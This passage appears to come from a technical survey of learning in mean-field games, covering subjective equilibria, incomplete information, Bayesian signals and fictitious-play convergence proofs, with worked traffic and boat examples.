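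The proof builds on an earlier theorem by the same three researchers and on a symmetry property. If players see the mean field, two players who use the same strategy also have the same limiting estimates, so they are both satisfied or both dissatisfied. This ensures that a path to equilibrium exists. When only some players are satisfied, the dissatisfied ones can all copy one satisfied player's strategy. The copying may make other players dissatisfied, but each round reduces the number of different strategies in use, so after finitely many rounds either everyone is satisfied or no one is. If no one is satisfied, all the players are free to change strategies and can move to an equilibrium at the same time.

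The players follow this route by chance, with some probability p > 0 in every block of L phases, where L is the length of the longest route needed. The probability that play has not reached an equilibrium after k blocks is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero. When the values are estimated, long enough phases make mistakes rare, and the probability of being in a subjective equilibrium in any late phase can be made as close to one as desired.

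The proof gives little information about speed, because p can be tiny. Yongacoglu and colleagues simulated an epidemic with 20 players, each of whom could go out, wait or seek treatment. Players saw their own health and whether at least 35% of the population was in bad health. Each had roughly 10²² strategies to choose from, so they would essentially never land on one particular combination by luck. Yet all 20 players were satisfied by the sixth phase in 58% of the 250 runs, and by the twentieth phase in 84%. The players were easy to satisfy because, with the margin for error, they accepted a loss equivalent to 1.3 per round, when going out was worth 5. They often settled on different strategies from one another.

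The simulation counted a run as a success when the players judged themselves satisfied, so it does not show how close they came to a true equilibrium. The theorem does not rule out that players who see the mean field settle on strategies that are not a true equilibrium, because their estimates may be wrong when their strategies differ from one another.

| What players see | When one player faces an ordinary problem | Does a subjective Q-equilibrium exist? |
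|---|---|---|
| Global state | Others use fixed memoryless strategies | Yes, and it is essentially a true equilibrium |
| Own state and mean field | Others also all use the same strategy | Yes, for any positive tolerance |
| Own state and compressed mean field | Not in general | Open |
| Own state only | Not in general | Open |

In the two open cases, the convergence theorem assumes that a subjective equilibrium exists. Yongacoglu and colleagues suggest a way to prove existence for large populations in which players see only their own states. In this setting, a mean-field equilibrium of the infinite game is close to a true equilibrium of the finite game if the population starts near its long-run distribution and small fluctuations in the crowd do not affect how players move.

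### Not knowing where the crowd started

Unlike independent learners, who know almost nothing about the game, players in the next group of models know its rules and one another's strategies but lack one fact. In *Mean Field Games with Incomplete Information* (Bertucci, 2022), players do not know the population's initial distribution, just as traders may not know what other traders hold. They therefore cannot calculate the flow, even though they know the strategy that everyone uses.

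Bertucci's first case is the blind game, in which players observe only their own position and not even the costs they incur. They share a belief that gives a probability to each possible initial distribution of the population. For each one, they calculate how the population would evolve if everyone used the strategy they expect. The probabilities never change, because players receive no new evidence. Each player then chooses a strategy that minimises the expected cost over all these possible flows. In equilibrium, this is the strategy everyone expected. Bertucci proves that such an equilibrium exists and gives results on when it is unique.

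Suppose only drivers from the north of the city can reach road A, and northerners are equally likely to make up 80% or 100% of all drivers. If each northerner takes A with probability q, the share of all drivers on A is 0.8q or q, which is 0.9q on average. Northerners are indifferent between the roads when 0.9q is 0.65, so q is about 0.72. The trip on A then takes 35 minutes if northerners make up 80% of drivers and 43 minutes if they make up 100%. In the blind game, northerners keep choosing A with this probability forever, although one road is always faster.

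In the second case, players see payments but not positions, so they can rule out every distribution that would have produced different payments. After one day of published travel times, drivers would know which city they live in. Northerners would change q to 0.81 or 0.65, and both roads would take 39 minutes. Players cannot always learn this much from payments, because different distributions can produce the same payments today and different ones tomorrow. What players learn also depends on everyone's behaviour, which determines the payments. Bertucci derives a master equation for this case but proves uniqueness only in part. The equation gives a player's expected remaining cost for each position and each state of the population's information.

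The blind game assumes that players learn nothing about the crowd from their own position. Bertucci justifies this on the grounds that each player is negligibly small, but a small player can still be typical. If players treated their starting point as a random draw from the unknown distribution, they would give more weight to distributions in which that point was common. A northerner would then think the 100% city more likely than the 80% one, with odds of 5 to 4. Players who learn from their own trajectories, as in the previous section, rely on this kind of inference.

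### Private signals about an unknown parameter

In *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games* (Shmaya and Ziliotto, 2024), players know the initial distribution but not a fixed number S that affects everyone's costs. For example, phone makers may spend years developing a product before they find out what customers want. Each wants its phone to be close to the customers' ideal, S, but different from its rivals' phones. During development, each firm does its own market research.

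Before the game, S has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each player's signals add up to a total Z that follows

dZ = S dt + σ dB,

where σ is the size of the noise and B is a random process, independent for each player. If the total at time t is z, then z/t is an estimate of S whose error has variance σ²/t. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with the prior and gives another normal distribution, with

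mean z/(t + σ²) and variance σ²/(σ² + t).

With σ = 1, the variance is 1/2 at time 1 and 1/10 at time 9. The weight on the player's own evidence z/t is t/(t + σ²), which rises from 1/2 to 9/10 between those times.

In general, a belief about an unknown number is a probability distribution that could take infinitely many numbers to describe. The normal distribution keeps the model manageable because the time and the total z are enough to describe the belief, whatever order the signals arrived in. A player's strategy therefore depends on time, position and z.

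As in other continuous mean-field games, an equilibrium combines a backward equation for a player's remaining cost with a forward equation for the population. The backward equation uses costs averaged over the player's belief, because the player does not know S. Each possible value of S has its own forward equation, because everyone's signals depend on the true value. Shmaya and Ziliotto prove that an equilibrium exists under standard smoothness conditions.

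They also prove that the equilibrium is unique if the Lasry-Lions condition holds separately for each value of S. They find this surprising because players never observe S, so a condition involving beliefs might have seemed more natural. By the usual uniqueness argument, the monotonicity sum for two equilibria, averaged over S, must be at most zero. This is impossible if the sum is positive for every S whenever the flows differ.

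These players learn only about S. They already know how the population would behave for each value of S, because the equilibrium takes that as given. For example, a phone maker doesn't know whether customers want large or small screens, but it knows what its rivals would build in each case. If it were wrong about its rivals, it would have no way to find out, because its signals depend only on S and it sees neither its rivals' positions nor its own running costs. The model shows how Bayesian players behave in an equilibrium but doesn't explain how they come to play one.

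### Private and common signals

With private signals, the population's behaviour is predictable once S is known. If S = 1 and σ = 1, the players' estimates of S at time 1 average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Individual players may be far off, but in a large population the distribution of estimates is always the same. If everyone received the same signal instead, they would all overestimate or underestimate S by the same amount, so the signal's error would act as common noise.

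The difference can be large. In the earlier example, rain adds 0.2 hours to the trip on A and drivers know the weather. Now suppose that it rains on half of all days and drivers have only a forecast that is right 80% of the time.

| | Share on A, dry day | Share on A, wet day |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows the weather | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Same forecast for everyone | 0.61, or 0.49 if the forecast is wrong | 0.49, or 0.61 if the forecast is wrong |
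| Separate forecast for each driver | 0.65 | 0.45 |

With a common forecast of rain, the expected delay on A is 0.16 hours, so 49% of drivers take it. If it stays dry, A takes 29 minutes. If the common forecast says dry but it rains, A takes 49 minutes. With separate forecasts, exactly 80% of drivers receive the right one each day. In equilibrium, drivers take A with probability 0.38 if their forecast says rain and 0.72 if it says dry. The errors then cancel out, so traffic is the same as if every driver knew the weather.

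This works only if the errors are independent and drivers know how others respond to their forecasts. Forecasts from different apps would still act as a common signal if the apps used the same weather station.

Ehud Kalai and Eran Shmaya had earlier studied common signals in repeated games where a large population doesn't know some basic fact about the game. Shmaya and Ziliotto describe this work as apparently the first on dynamic games with a continuum of players who must learn such a fact. Since all players see the same signals, they share a single belief about the unknown fact in every period, but each player must know how the population behaves after every possible history of signals. Games with a common signal about an unknown parameter reduce to games with common noise, but games with private signals need their own system of equations.

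### Noisy signals of what others are doing

Players can also receive signals about the population itself. In *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, Iijima and Oyama (2025) consider a population of N players. Players leave at random times, at an average rate of one per unit of time, and new players replace them. Each new player sees a noisy signal of how many people currently choose each action, then picks an action and keeps it until leaving. Players discount future payoffs at rate r.

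Without noise, a single player can matter however large the population is. Suppose contributing to a public good costs c, and everyone receives a benefit equal to the share of players who contribute. Contributing is worse than free riding whatever the others do. But suppose new players contribute only if everybody else does. One free rider then causes all later arrivals to free ride, and the share of contributors falls like e⁻ᵗ. In a large population, the free rider's average payoff, weighted by the chance of still being there and by discounting, is

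(1 + r) ∫ e^(−(1 + r)t) e⁻ᵗ dt = (1 + r)/(2 + r), integrated over all t ≥ 0.

If c is below 1/(2 + r), a contributor gets 1 − c, which is more than a player gets by not contributing. Everyone contributing is then an equilibrium for every sufficiently large N, but not in the mean-field game. The prisoner's dilemma of Doncel and colleagues shows the same gap.

Iijima and Oyama assume that signals are noisy enough that a small change in the population causes only a proportionally small change in their probabilities. In a population of N players, one free rider changes the share of contributors by 1/N, and so changes the probability of a newcomer's reaction by at most a constant divided by N. Later reactions can build on earlier ones, but their effect on a player who discounts the future still vanishes as N grows. In every equilibrium of a large population, players therefore act almost as if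 they had no influence on anyone, and nobody contributes to the public good. The mean-field approximation is also equally accurate for all strategies, so the population size needed for a given accuracy does not depend on which equilibrium is played.

Noise can even determine which equilibrium occurs. Suppose a new technology is worth the share of people who use it, while the old one is always worth 0.6. If newcomers see the shares exactly, there can be many equilibria, each with its own threshold at which newcomers start to adopt the new technology. Iijima and Oyama prove that if players are patient enough, only one equilibrium remains when the population becomes large first and the noise then becomes small. In this equilibrium, every newcomer chooses the action that would be best if all shares from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The new technology would then be worth 0.5 on average, so every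 newcomer chooses the old one, even if the whole population starts with the new technology and would get 1 each if they all kept using it.

Like Shmaya and Ziliotto's players, these newcomers already know the strategy everyone else uses. They need the signal only to estimate how many people currently choose each action.

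## Estimating strategies from observations generated by symmetry, from 2025

Unlike Iijima and Oyama's newcomers, the player in *The Learning Approach to Games* (İşeri and Bayraktar, 2025) does not know which strategies the others use. It knows the rules of the game and the population's initial distribution, but it never observes the other players. It estimates their strategies by working out what it would do in their place.

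### A player defined by how it learns

İşeri and Bayraktar model a player as a sequence of observations that grows over time, learning algorithms that turn these observations into estimates, and a behaviour that turns the estimates into a plan. The plan gives a possibly random action for each situation.

Game theory usually describes players only by their options and costs. İşeri and Bayraktar agree that this description is enough for a central planner who wants to announce a stable traffic or health policy, since each person will judge the policy by their own interests. They argue that predicting players who are still learning about one another requires more than their options and costs.

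In the general version, a player can estimate how far ahead it can plan, how actions change the state, the cost of each step, how good the plan's final state is, what strategies the others will use, and which of its own strategies is best. A chess player, for example, knows how the pieces move but has to estimate nearly everything else. If the player is unsure of these values, it draws one possible set at random and chooses the best strategy for that set, a method called Thompson sampling. Such players randomise because they are uncertain, and they randomise less as they learn.

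The mean-field version holds every estimate constant except the one of the population's strategies. In the general version, this estimate can depend on the player's own strategy, because opponents may react to that strategy. In the mean-field version it doesn't, because a representative player is too small for anyone to react to.

### A belief about whole populations

The player's estimate is a probability distribution over joint distributions of states and strategies. Here, a strategy is a complete plan rather than a single action. Each joint distribution Ξ gives the share of the population that is in each state and follows each strategy. The population is homogeneous if everyone follows the same strategy and heterogeneous if players in the same state may follow different ones.

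*Set Values for Mean Field Games* (Iseri and Zhang, 2021) had shown that, in games with finitely many states, this distinction affects which equilibrium costs are possible as the number of players N grows. If players in the same state may choose differently, these costs approach those of a mean-field game with randomised strategies, but if everyone must follow the same non-random strategy, they approach those of a mean-field game without randomisation.

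A belief of this kind contains both population shares and the probabilities a player assigns to them, and the two are easy to confuse. In the two-road game, one driver may be certain that 65% of drivers take A. Another may think there is a 65% chance that everyone takes A and a 35% chance that everyone takes B. Both expect a trip on A to take 39 minutes on average, but the first driver expects 39 minutes every day, while the second expects either an hour or no time at all.

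If the belief gives weight B(Ξ) to each possible population, the expected cost of a strategy π is

Ĵ(π) = Σ B(Ξ) J(π, M(Ξ)), summed over all Ξ with positive weight,

where M(Ξ) is the flow that the population Ξ produces.

The players in Bertucci's blind game also hold a belief about whole populations, but they know the strategy and are unsure of the starting distribution. Bertucci notes that in an ordinary mean-field game, players who know the starting distribution have the same equilibria as players who watch the population throughout. Players who know both the starting distribution and the strategy to expect can calculate everything else. İşeri and Bayraktar's player isn't given the strategy and has to work it out by its own reasoning.

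### Generating observations from imagined copies

The player starts with a guess that everyone uses some strategy π⁰, so its first belief B₀ puts all its weight on that population. Each round of learning then has four steps:

1. For every population that has weight in the belief, calculate the flow from the known starting distribution.
2. Find a strategy πⁿ⁺¹ with the lowest expected cost Ĵ. If several strategies tie, choose one by a fixed rule or at random.
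3. Assume that all other players are identical and have therefore reached the same conclusion. Record "everyone uses πⁿ⁺¹" as a new observation.
4. Move the belief part of the way towards this observation:

Bₙ₊₁ = (1 − c)Bₙ + c δₙ₊₁.

Here δₙ₊₁ puts all its weight on the population in which everyone uses πⁿ⁺¹, and c is a number between 0 and 1. İşeri and Bayraktar call this a naive algorithm. They assume the player always finds an exact best response, and for simplicity they let it consider only homogeneous populations.

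Each round is a stage in one player's thinking, since no one plays the game between rounds. In Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo's fictitious play, by contrast, the whole population moves in every round and everyone observes the resulting flow.

Suppose a driver in the two-road game uses c = 0.1 and first guesses that everyone takes B. The weight on "everyone takes A" then moves exactly as the real share on A does when one driver in ten reconsiders each day, so it ends up between 0.585 and 0.685. The driver eventually plans to take A in 7 rounds out of every 11. If c shrinks like 1/n instead, the weight converges to 0.65, as in fictitious play, and the driver plans to take A in 65% of rounds.

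The algorithm of İşeri and Bayraktar matches fictitious play only if the trip time on A is proportional to the traffic. Fictitious play averages the flows and then calculates the cost of the average, while their algorithm calculates the cost of each flow and then averages the costs. Suppose A takes m² hours and B takes 0.65² = 0.4225 hours. Under fictitious play, the average share on A still converges to 0.65. But a driver who imagines only homogeneous populations expects A to take an hour if everyone is there and no time if nobody is. The expected time on A then equals the weight on "everyone takes A", which settles at 0.4225. This is not an equilibrium, because if 42.25% of drivers took A, the trip would take about 11 minutes on A and 25 minutes on B.

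İşeri and Bayraktar leave open whether the two methods are equivalent in potential games, the class for which Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo proved convergence. The example with m² has a potential, so the two methods are not equivalent in every potential game. They may still agree when best responses change smoothly. If the generated strategies converge, the belief eventually puts nearly all its weight near one flow, and it no longer matters whether the player averages flows or costs. The existing proof does not show that the generated strategies converge, because it measures progress at the average flow.

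A different reading of step 4 would remove the discrepancy. The player could conclude that a share c of the population switches to the new strategy, rather than that everyone switches with probability c. It would then believe in a single population whose members use different strategies. As long as the population does not affect transitions, this population's flow is the average of the earlier flows, and the method becomes fictitious play.

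### Uncertain equilibrium

Since the driver with c = 0.1 never stops changing plans, İşeri and Bayraktar need a notion of equilibrium that does not require behaviour to settle. Let Υₙ be the planned behaviour after n rounds, and let d measure the distance between two behaviours. A behaviour Υ* is an (ε, r, δ)-uncertain equilibrium under a given learning algorithm if it meets two conditions:

- As learning continues, the player's plan costs at most ε more than the best available one, when the player judges both by its own current estimates.
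- Whatever estimates the player starts from, P(lim inf d(Υ*, Υₙ) > r) ≤ δ.

The limit inferior (lim inf) is the lowest level to which the distance keeps returning. So the second condition means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, behaviour keeps returning to within about r of Υ*, no matter how long learning has lasted. If there are several learners, they must all be close to their parts of Υ* at the same time. The original version of the paper required only that players return after starting from the equilibrium. The February 2026 revision requires a return from any starting point, and its definition for mean-field games uses only ε and δ.

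Convergence would require the limit superior, lim sup, to be small instead. This is the highest level to which the distance keeps returning, so a small value means that behaviour eventually stays near Υ*. Take Υ* to be "take A" in the two-road game, and let the distance be 0 when the driver plans A and 1 when the driver plans B. With c = 0.1, the distances eventually repeat the pattern

0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.

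The lim inf is 0 and the lim sup is 1, so "take A" recurs without being a limit. "Take B" also recurs. Both are uncertain equilibria even when ε and δ are zero, but neither is a mean-field equilibrium.

Recurrence is a weak requirement. A player who chooses from a finite list of strategies must choose at least one of them infinitely often, so some strategy is certain to recur from any given starting point. The definition is stricter than this because the same strategy must recur from every starting point. Even then, it can recur less and less often, so a strategy that a player adopts only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still counts as recurrent.

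İşeri and Bayraktar prove that behaviour recurs if the estimates keep returning to one point and behaviour varies continuously with them. The result does not cover the two-road driver, because the driver's plan jumps from one road to the other, but the driver's behaviour recurs anyway.

İşeri and Bayraktar note that if the step size c shrinks very fast, the player may settle on one extreme action or the other, depending on the initial guess. Suppose c is 0.1 in the first round and halves in every later one. A driver who starts from "everyone takes B" never gives "everyone takes A" a weight above 0.19, and so always plans to take A. A driver who starts from "everyone takes A" never lowers that weight below 0.81, and always plans to take B. Each driver's behaviour converges and is optimal under the driver's own estimates. But if the whole city started from "everyone takes B", all the drivers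 would take A every day, expecting a trip of at most 11 minutes and spending an hour on the road.

An uncertain equilibrium can exist where a mean-field equilibrium does not. In one example from İşeri and Bayraktar, the best action is always one of two extremes, depending on the population's average, and neither remains best when everyone chooses it. Players are never indifferent between the extremes, so there is no mean-field equilibrium even if they may randomise. The learning algorithm still runs, and with a constant c the player keeps returning to both extremes. The same can happen when road A has a traffic light that switches on at a certain level of traffic. If the light adds enough delay, A is strictly faster than the alternative below that level and strictly slower at or above it, so no split of the traffic is stable.

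### Why competing players might not converge

İşeri and Bayraktar regard convergence as a form of cooperation and see no reason to expect it from competitors. They argue that a definition using lim sup would unrealistically require players to remain in one equilibrium forever. They also want equilibria to include cases where players switch between several patterns of behaviour or occasionally leave a pattern to explore.

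A two-player game illustrates the argument. In each round, both players choose a probability of moving to state 1 instead of state 0. The first player receives a bonus proportional to the probability it chooses, for example 50 cents when the probability is one, but loses a dollar if the second player ends up in state 1. The second player loses a dollar whenever the two end up in different states, so it wants to imitate the first.

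A single round has only one Nash equilibrium. The first player always gains by raising its probability of moving to state 1, so it moves there for certain, and the second player follows. The first player then loses 50 cents per round. Neither player would lose anything if both stayed in state 0. If the second player stayed in state 0, the first could earn an average of 20 cents by moving to state 1 in 40% of rounds.

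By the folk theorem, almost any outcome of an infinitely repeated game can occur in equilibrium. İşeri and Bayraktar object that this requires players to be certain of what their opponents will do at every future stage, and that the theorem does not predict which outcome will occur.

The simulations instead use players who learn. The second player copies the first player's state when that state has recently been consistent, and experiments when the pattern is unclear. The first player raises its probability while the second stays in state 0. Once the second begins to follow it to state 1, the first tries actions it has not used recently. Each player trains several small neural networks to estimate its opponent's response and its own costs, and the differences among the networks represent the player's uncertainty.

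Each player also has an expectation of the best result it can achieve. İşeri and Bayraktar call a player desperate if none of its current estimates reaches that expectation. A desperate player adjusts its estimates to make other actions look better until it tries them. This is how the first player escapes the Nash equilibrium.

The players' actions therefore keep changing partly because of how the players are designed. İşeri and Bayraktar acknowledge that ordinary Q-learning would converge to fixed actions in this game, and they take this as a sign that the learning algorithm matters as much as the game's rules. The simulation shows that reasonable-looking learning rules can keep actions changing, but not that real competitors use such rules.

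The argument is also weaker in a very large population. The first player keeps changing because it can influence the second. A driver among a million others cannot influence anyone, and so has no strategic reason to keep changing roads. In the two-road game, plans fail to settle only because the best response jumps.

### When the other players are not copies

Drivers who assume symmetry can waste time even when the assumption is true. If all drivers are exact copies and act on the same round of their reasoning, they all take the same road on any given day. With c = 1/n, they waste as much time as drivers who use fictitious play.

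Now suppose that the others are different. They pay a toll on B that is worth 0.25 hours to them, while one driver has a free pass and does not know about the toll. For the others, B effectively costs 0.9 hours, so in equilibrium 90% of them take A. The driver with the pass assumes that everyone is like itself and, after many rounds of simulation with c = 1/n, takes A 65% of the time. Its average trip lasts

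0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.8125 hours,

or nearly 49 minutes, when 39 minutes were available on B. If the real share on A is m, the same driver loses 0.65(m − 0.65) hours per trip when m is above 0.65 and 0.35(0.65 − m) hours when it is below.

More simulation does not help. It only brings the belief closer to 0.65, because every generated observation comes from the driver's own costs. An uncertain equilibrium does not require correct estimates. The driver meets both of its conditions with ε = 0, because the driver's plans are optimal under its own estimates and keep recurring.

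A single trip on A would reveal the error, because it would take 54 minutes, and the driver considers only two populations possible, one in which the trip takes an hour and one in which it takes no time. In Bertucci's blind game, too, players can keep their original belief only because they do not observe their costs. Yongacoglu and colleagues' subjective Q-equilibrium also depends on players' own estimates, but players form those estimates from the costs they have incurred. The driver with the pass would therefore not be in equilibrium and would change strategy.

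### Different first guesses

Players with the same costs may still start from different guesses. İşeri and Bayraktar say that, even in a symmetric situation, there is no general reason to expect one distribution to describe every player's estimates. Their mean-field algorithm nevertheless has each player assume that all the others share its estimates, and they do not analyse what happens when that assumption is false.

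Learning can go wrong in the version of the messaging game where each user's penalty is the share of people on the other service, plus 0.2 for users of B. Someone who starts by assuming that everyone uses A finds A best and never switches, and the same happens with B. Suppose 30% of people start from A and 70% from B. Those on A expect a penalty of 0 but get 0.7, and those on B expect 0.2 but get 0.5. The people on A could each lower their penalty by 0.2 by switching, but they don't because they keep simulating a population in which everyone is on A.

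In the two-road game, play can improve when drivers start with different guesses. Drivers whose plans alternate at different times spread over both roads, so daily traffic can be close to 0.65 even though each driver imagines that everyone moves together. The effect of different first guesses on real play therefore depends on the game, and no general theorem covers it.

Shmaya and Ziliotto come closest, because private signals give their players different beliefs. But the players all start from the same prior and know how the others respond to signals. Shmaya and Ziliotto suggest that one might describe each player by its position, signals and belief about the population's distribution. This belief resembles İşeri and Bayraktar's estimate, but a theory that combined the two would also have to explain how players learn one another's strategies.

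### Choosing among several equilibria

Iseri and Zhang propose studying the set of all costs that players can have in equilibrium, which they call the set value of the game. In this messaging game, the set is {0, 0.2, 0.6}, where 0.6 is the cost when 40% of people use A. If everyone must make the same choice without randomising, the set is {0, 0.2}. Iseri and Zhang argue that players should first find the possible costs and then look for one approximate equilibrium for each. They leave the choice among those costs to future research.

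Generated observations do not solve this problem, because the first guess determines the outcome. "Use A" and "use B" are both uncertain equilibria under the original definition, since a player who starts from either one stays there. Neither qualifies under the revised definition, which requires a strategy to recur from every starting point. A player could run the simulation from many first guesses and compare the results, but would still need a reason to think the others would choose the same one.

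### Combining generated and real observations

The general framework of İşeri and Bayraktar allows both real and generated observations, but their mean-field algorithm uses only generated ones. A simple calculation shows why it is not obvious how to combine the two. Suppose the driver with the free pass averages all its observations of traffic on A, as in fictitious play, and in every round gives half the weight to the real share of 0.9 and half to its own simulated response. Its belief still settles at 0.65, and it takes A 40% of the time. The average trip falls only from nearly 49 minutes to 45. The driver learns to take B every day only if real observations receive more than about 72% of the weight.

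The driver could instead simulate first, then stop and add real observations to the generated ones. With c = 1/n and every observation weighted equally, three days of real traffic at 0.9 are enough to make the driver choose B from then on, however many rounds were simulated. So few days are needed because the simulation ends almost exactly where the driver is indifferent.

In the messaging game, the same procedure can be extremely slow. A player who has simulated 100 rounds in which everyone uses A, and then sees a real share of 0.3 using A each day, needs more than 600 days before the average falls below 0.4 and B looks better. How much weight a player should give generated data depends on how likely the others are to be copies, which the player cannot learn by simulating them.

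To learn from real observations, a player's belief must also include heterogeneous populations, which İşeri and Bayraktar's estimate allows but their simple algorithm leaves out. A player who considers only homogeneous populations assigns zero probability to a 90% share on A, and Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability. The player would not need to know who took which road, since anonymous observations of the traffic are enough to choose a best response.

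## Learning from other players' observed actions, 2026

*Learning Controls in Mean Field Games* (Meynard, 2026) proposes a version of fictitious play that uses information about individual players as well as the crowd as a whole. Players watch one another's paths and actions and average what each player did, whereas in the 2015 scheme of Cardaliaguet and Hadikhanloo they average the distribution of positions.

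The rule is meant for mean-field games of controls, where "control" is the engineering term for an action that can change over time. In these games, a player's cost depends on the other players' actions as well as their states, so the mean field is the joint distribution of states and actions. *Mean Field Game of Controls and An Application To Trade Crowding* (Cardaliaguet and Lehalle, 2016) studies asset managers who each have many shares to buy or sell by the end of the day. The price moves in proportion to everyone's net trading speed, so a manager needs to know how fast the others are trading.

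In a simpler example, half of a fleet of boats starts 3 km west of a harbour and half starts 3 km east. Each boat picks a velocity a for one hour and burns a²/2 units of fuel at a price of 1 + S per unit, where S is the average of everyone's squared velocity. At the end, it also pays half the square of its remaining distance from the harbour. The crowd's actions set the price that multiplies a boat's own fuel use, so its cost doesn't split into a private part and a crowd part. A boat that expects a given S should head for the harbour at 3/(2 + S) km/h. In equilibrium, all boats travel at 1 km/h and the fuel price is 2.

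### Averaging each player's actions

Players begin with a shared belief about the path and actions of every player. Each round then has four steps:

1. Players calculate the joint distribution of positions and actions that this belief implies at each moment.
2. Everyone plays a best response to that distribution.
3. Everyone observes the resulting paths and actions.
4. For each player separately, the believed action ᾱⁿ moves part of the way towards the observed action αⁿ:

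ᾱⁿ⁺¹ = (1 − ηₙ)ᾱⁿ + ηₙαⁿ.

The step size ηₙ lies between 0 and 1. If the boats first believe that nobody will move, and then give all observed rounds equal weight, their speeds over five rounds are

1.50, 0.71, 0.93, 0.97, 0.98.

In Meynard's games, an action is a velocity, and any noise is added to the player's movement. So if a player has the same starting point and noise in every round, taking the average of its past actions moves it along the average of its past paths. The belief then consists of positions and actions that the population could produce together.

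The 2015 proof replaces the different velocities of players at the same position with their average. This makes no difference when costs depend only on positions, but in a game like the boat game, averaging could change the fuel price.

Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer had already included a price in their version of fictitious play for potential games. As far as Meynard knows, the new rule is the first to handle general games in which a player's own action and the crowd's behaviour interact in the cost.

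### How the potential forces convergence

The proof requires a potential. For the boats, this is S/2 + S²/4 plus the average final payment. Write 𝒥(α) for the potential when the players' actions are α, and measure the gap between best response and belief by

gₙ = E[ ∫ |αⁿ − ᾱⁿ|² dt ].

When everyone's actions change slightly, the potential changes at the same rate as the average player's cost against the current belief. Meynard assumes that this cost is strongly convex in the player's own actions, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount c > 0 everywhere. Its slope from the belief towards the best response is therefore at most −cgₙ. Taking a step of size ηₙ also changes the distribution, which alters the slope by an amount proportional to ηₙ. The result is

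𝒥(ᾱⁿ⁺¹) − 𝒥(ᾱⁿ) ≤ (−cηₙ + Cηₙ²) gₙ,

where C depends on the length of the game and on how sensitive marginal costs are to the crowd. For the boats, the potential starts at 4.50 and falls to 3.52, 2.78 and 2.76 over the first three rounds. Its minimum is 2.75.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as with ηₙ = 1/(n + 1). The potential is bounded below, so the sum of ηₙgₙ is finite. Because gₙ changes by at most a constant times ηₙ each round, it must then tend to zero, as in the 2015 proof.

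The error in the 2015 proof was C/n² regardless of the gap's size. Here the error shrinks with the gap, so the potential falls in every round once the steps are small enough. Meynard's theorems require shrinking steps, but the inequality implies that a small enough fixed step would also bring the gap to zero, because the sum of gₙ itself would then be finite.

### Limits with common noise

Once the gap is small, the belief is nearly a best response to itself. This does not show that beliefs approach an equilibrium, because they may have no limit. Common noise makes this a serious problem, since players have a separate belief for every possible history of the noise.

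Suppose that in round n the crowd goes left if the nth binary digit of some random number is 0, and right if it is 1. The number determines the crowd's direction in every round, but the rule that maps the number to a direction never converges. The joint probability distribution of the number and the direction still converges, to one in which the crowd goes left or right with equal probability, independently of the number.

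Meynard's first theorem shows that every limit point under this weaker kind of convergence is a measure-valued equilibrium, in which the flow may contain randomness that the common noise does not explain. In such an equilibrium, no player can lower its expected cost by deviating, even with a strategy that responds to what the crowd has done so far. If there are several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the players approach. Without common noise, the actions should also converge to equilibria under mild extra conditions, but Meynard only sketches the proof.

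The second theorem assumes that the potential is convex in the players' positions and actions. This means that if each player averages its behaviour in two scenarios, the resulting potential is no higher than the average of the two original potentials, and strictly lower if the actions differed. The boats' potential meets this condition. Under this assumption, there is only one equilibrium, and the distance between it and the latest best response is at most a constant times √gₙ. The players' actions therefore converge to equilibrium, even with common noise. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence.

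Delarue and Vasileiadis (2021) had already proved that a form of fictitious play converges with common noise outside monotone games, though Meynard believes the first theorem is the first such result. Their proof, in *Exploration noise for learning linear-quadratic mean field games*, covers the linear-quadratic games described earlier, in which the noise itself makes learning converge. It applies to a "tilted" version of fictitious play, which shifts the common noise according to the current estimate of the crowd's strategy, then reweights the probabilities to compensate. They could not prove convergence for the ordinary rule.

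### What the theorems assume

Besides a potential with a lower limit, Meynard makes two main assumptions:

- **Regularity.** Marginal costs grow at most linearly, and a small change in the crowd causes at most a proportional change in them. The boats' costs violate this at very high speeds, but no boat in the example ever wants to go faster than 1.5 km/h.
- **Convexity for each player.** For any fixed crowd, the final cost is convex in the player's own position. The running cost is convex in position and action together, and strongly convex in the action.

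The first theorem does not require costs to be monotone or convex in the distribution, nor does it require players to face individual noise. Players can move in ordinary space, whereas the 2015 proof for potential games used a torus.

Convexity in a player's own position is still a strong requirement. If players dislike crowds, the cost of a position usually peaks where the crowd is densest, so it is not convex there. Such a game meets the requirement only if its other costs are convex enough to compensate. The two-road game doesn't meet it either, because there is no action halfway between taking A and taking B. Drivers could average their probabilities of taking A, but their expected cost is linear in that probability, so it is not strongly convex unless they also value randomising.

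### Who did what

Now suppose all the boats start from the same quay. On the first day, half go east and half go west, all at 1 km/h. On the second day, they swap directions.

| Belief after two days | Velocities expected | Fuel price expected |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the distributions | Half at +1, half at −1 | 2 |
| Average of each boat's actions | All at 0 | 1 |

The actual price was 2 on both days. If the boats had kept their directions instead of swapping, each boat's average would have been +1 or −1, and both methods would have predicted a price of 2. Someone who only counted the boats at each velocity would have recorded the same data either way.

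The example shows that anonymous observations do not always determine a player's belief under this rule, though Meynard does not discuss such observations. Players need to know which actions on different days came from the same player. İşeri and Bayraktar's player does not have this problem because it generates its observations by assuming that everyone is like itself.

Anonymous data are enough if costs depend only on the crowd's average action, because both methods give the same average. In Cardaliaguet and Lehalle's model, for example, asset managers see only a noisy measurement of the net trading speed each day, and on day n they move their estimates towards it by a step of order 1/n. They may differ in their estimates and their attitudes to risk. If trading has a small enough effect on the price, the distance between the estimates and the equilibrium ends up being at most a constant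 times the largest measurement error. The proof doesn't require the game to have a potential. Cardaliaguet and Lehalle note that investment banks already send their clients regular reports on recent flows.

In other games, an observer can sometimes use a player's starting position instead of its name. Under Meynard's assumptions, everyone has a single best response and uses the same feedback strategy, which gives an action for each time and position. Without individual noise, players who start in the same place act the same way in any given round, so swapping cannot happen. An observer of the boats near the harbour then needs only the velocity of the boats from the west and the velocity of the boats from the east.

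With individual noise, players who start at the same point follow different paths. Identifying players by name doesn't solve this, because the same person may face different noise in the next round. Meynard suggests that each "player" in the rule could represent everyone with a particular starting point and path of noise. An observer with a complete record of someone's positions and actions can recover the noise, since it is the part of the movement that the actions don't explain. Complete trajectories would therefore be enough, even without names.

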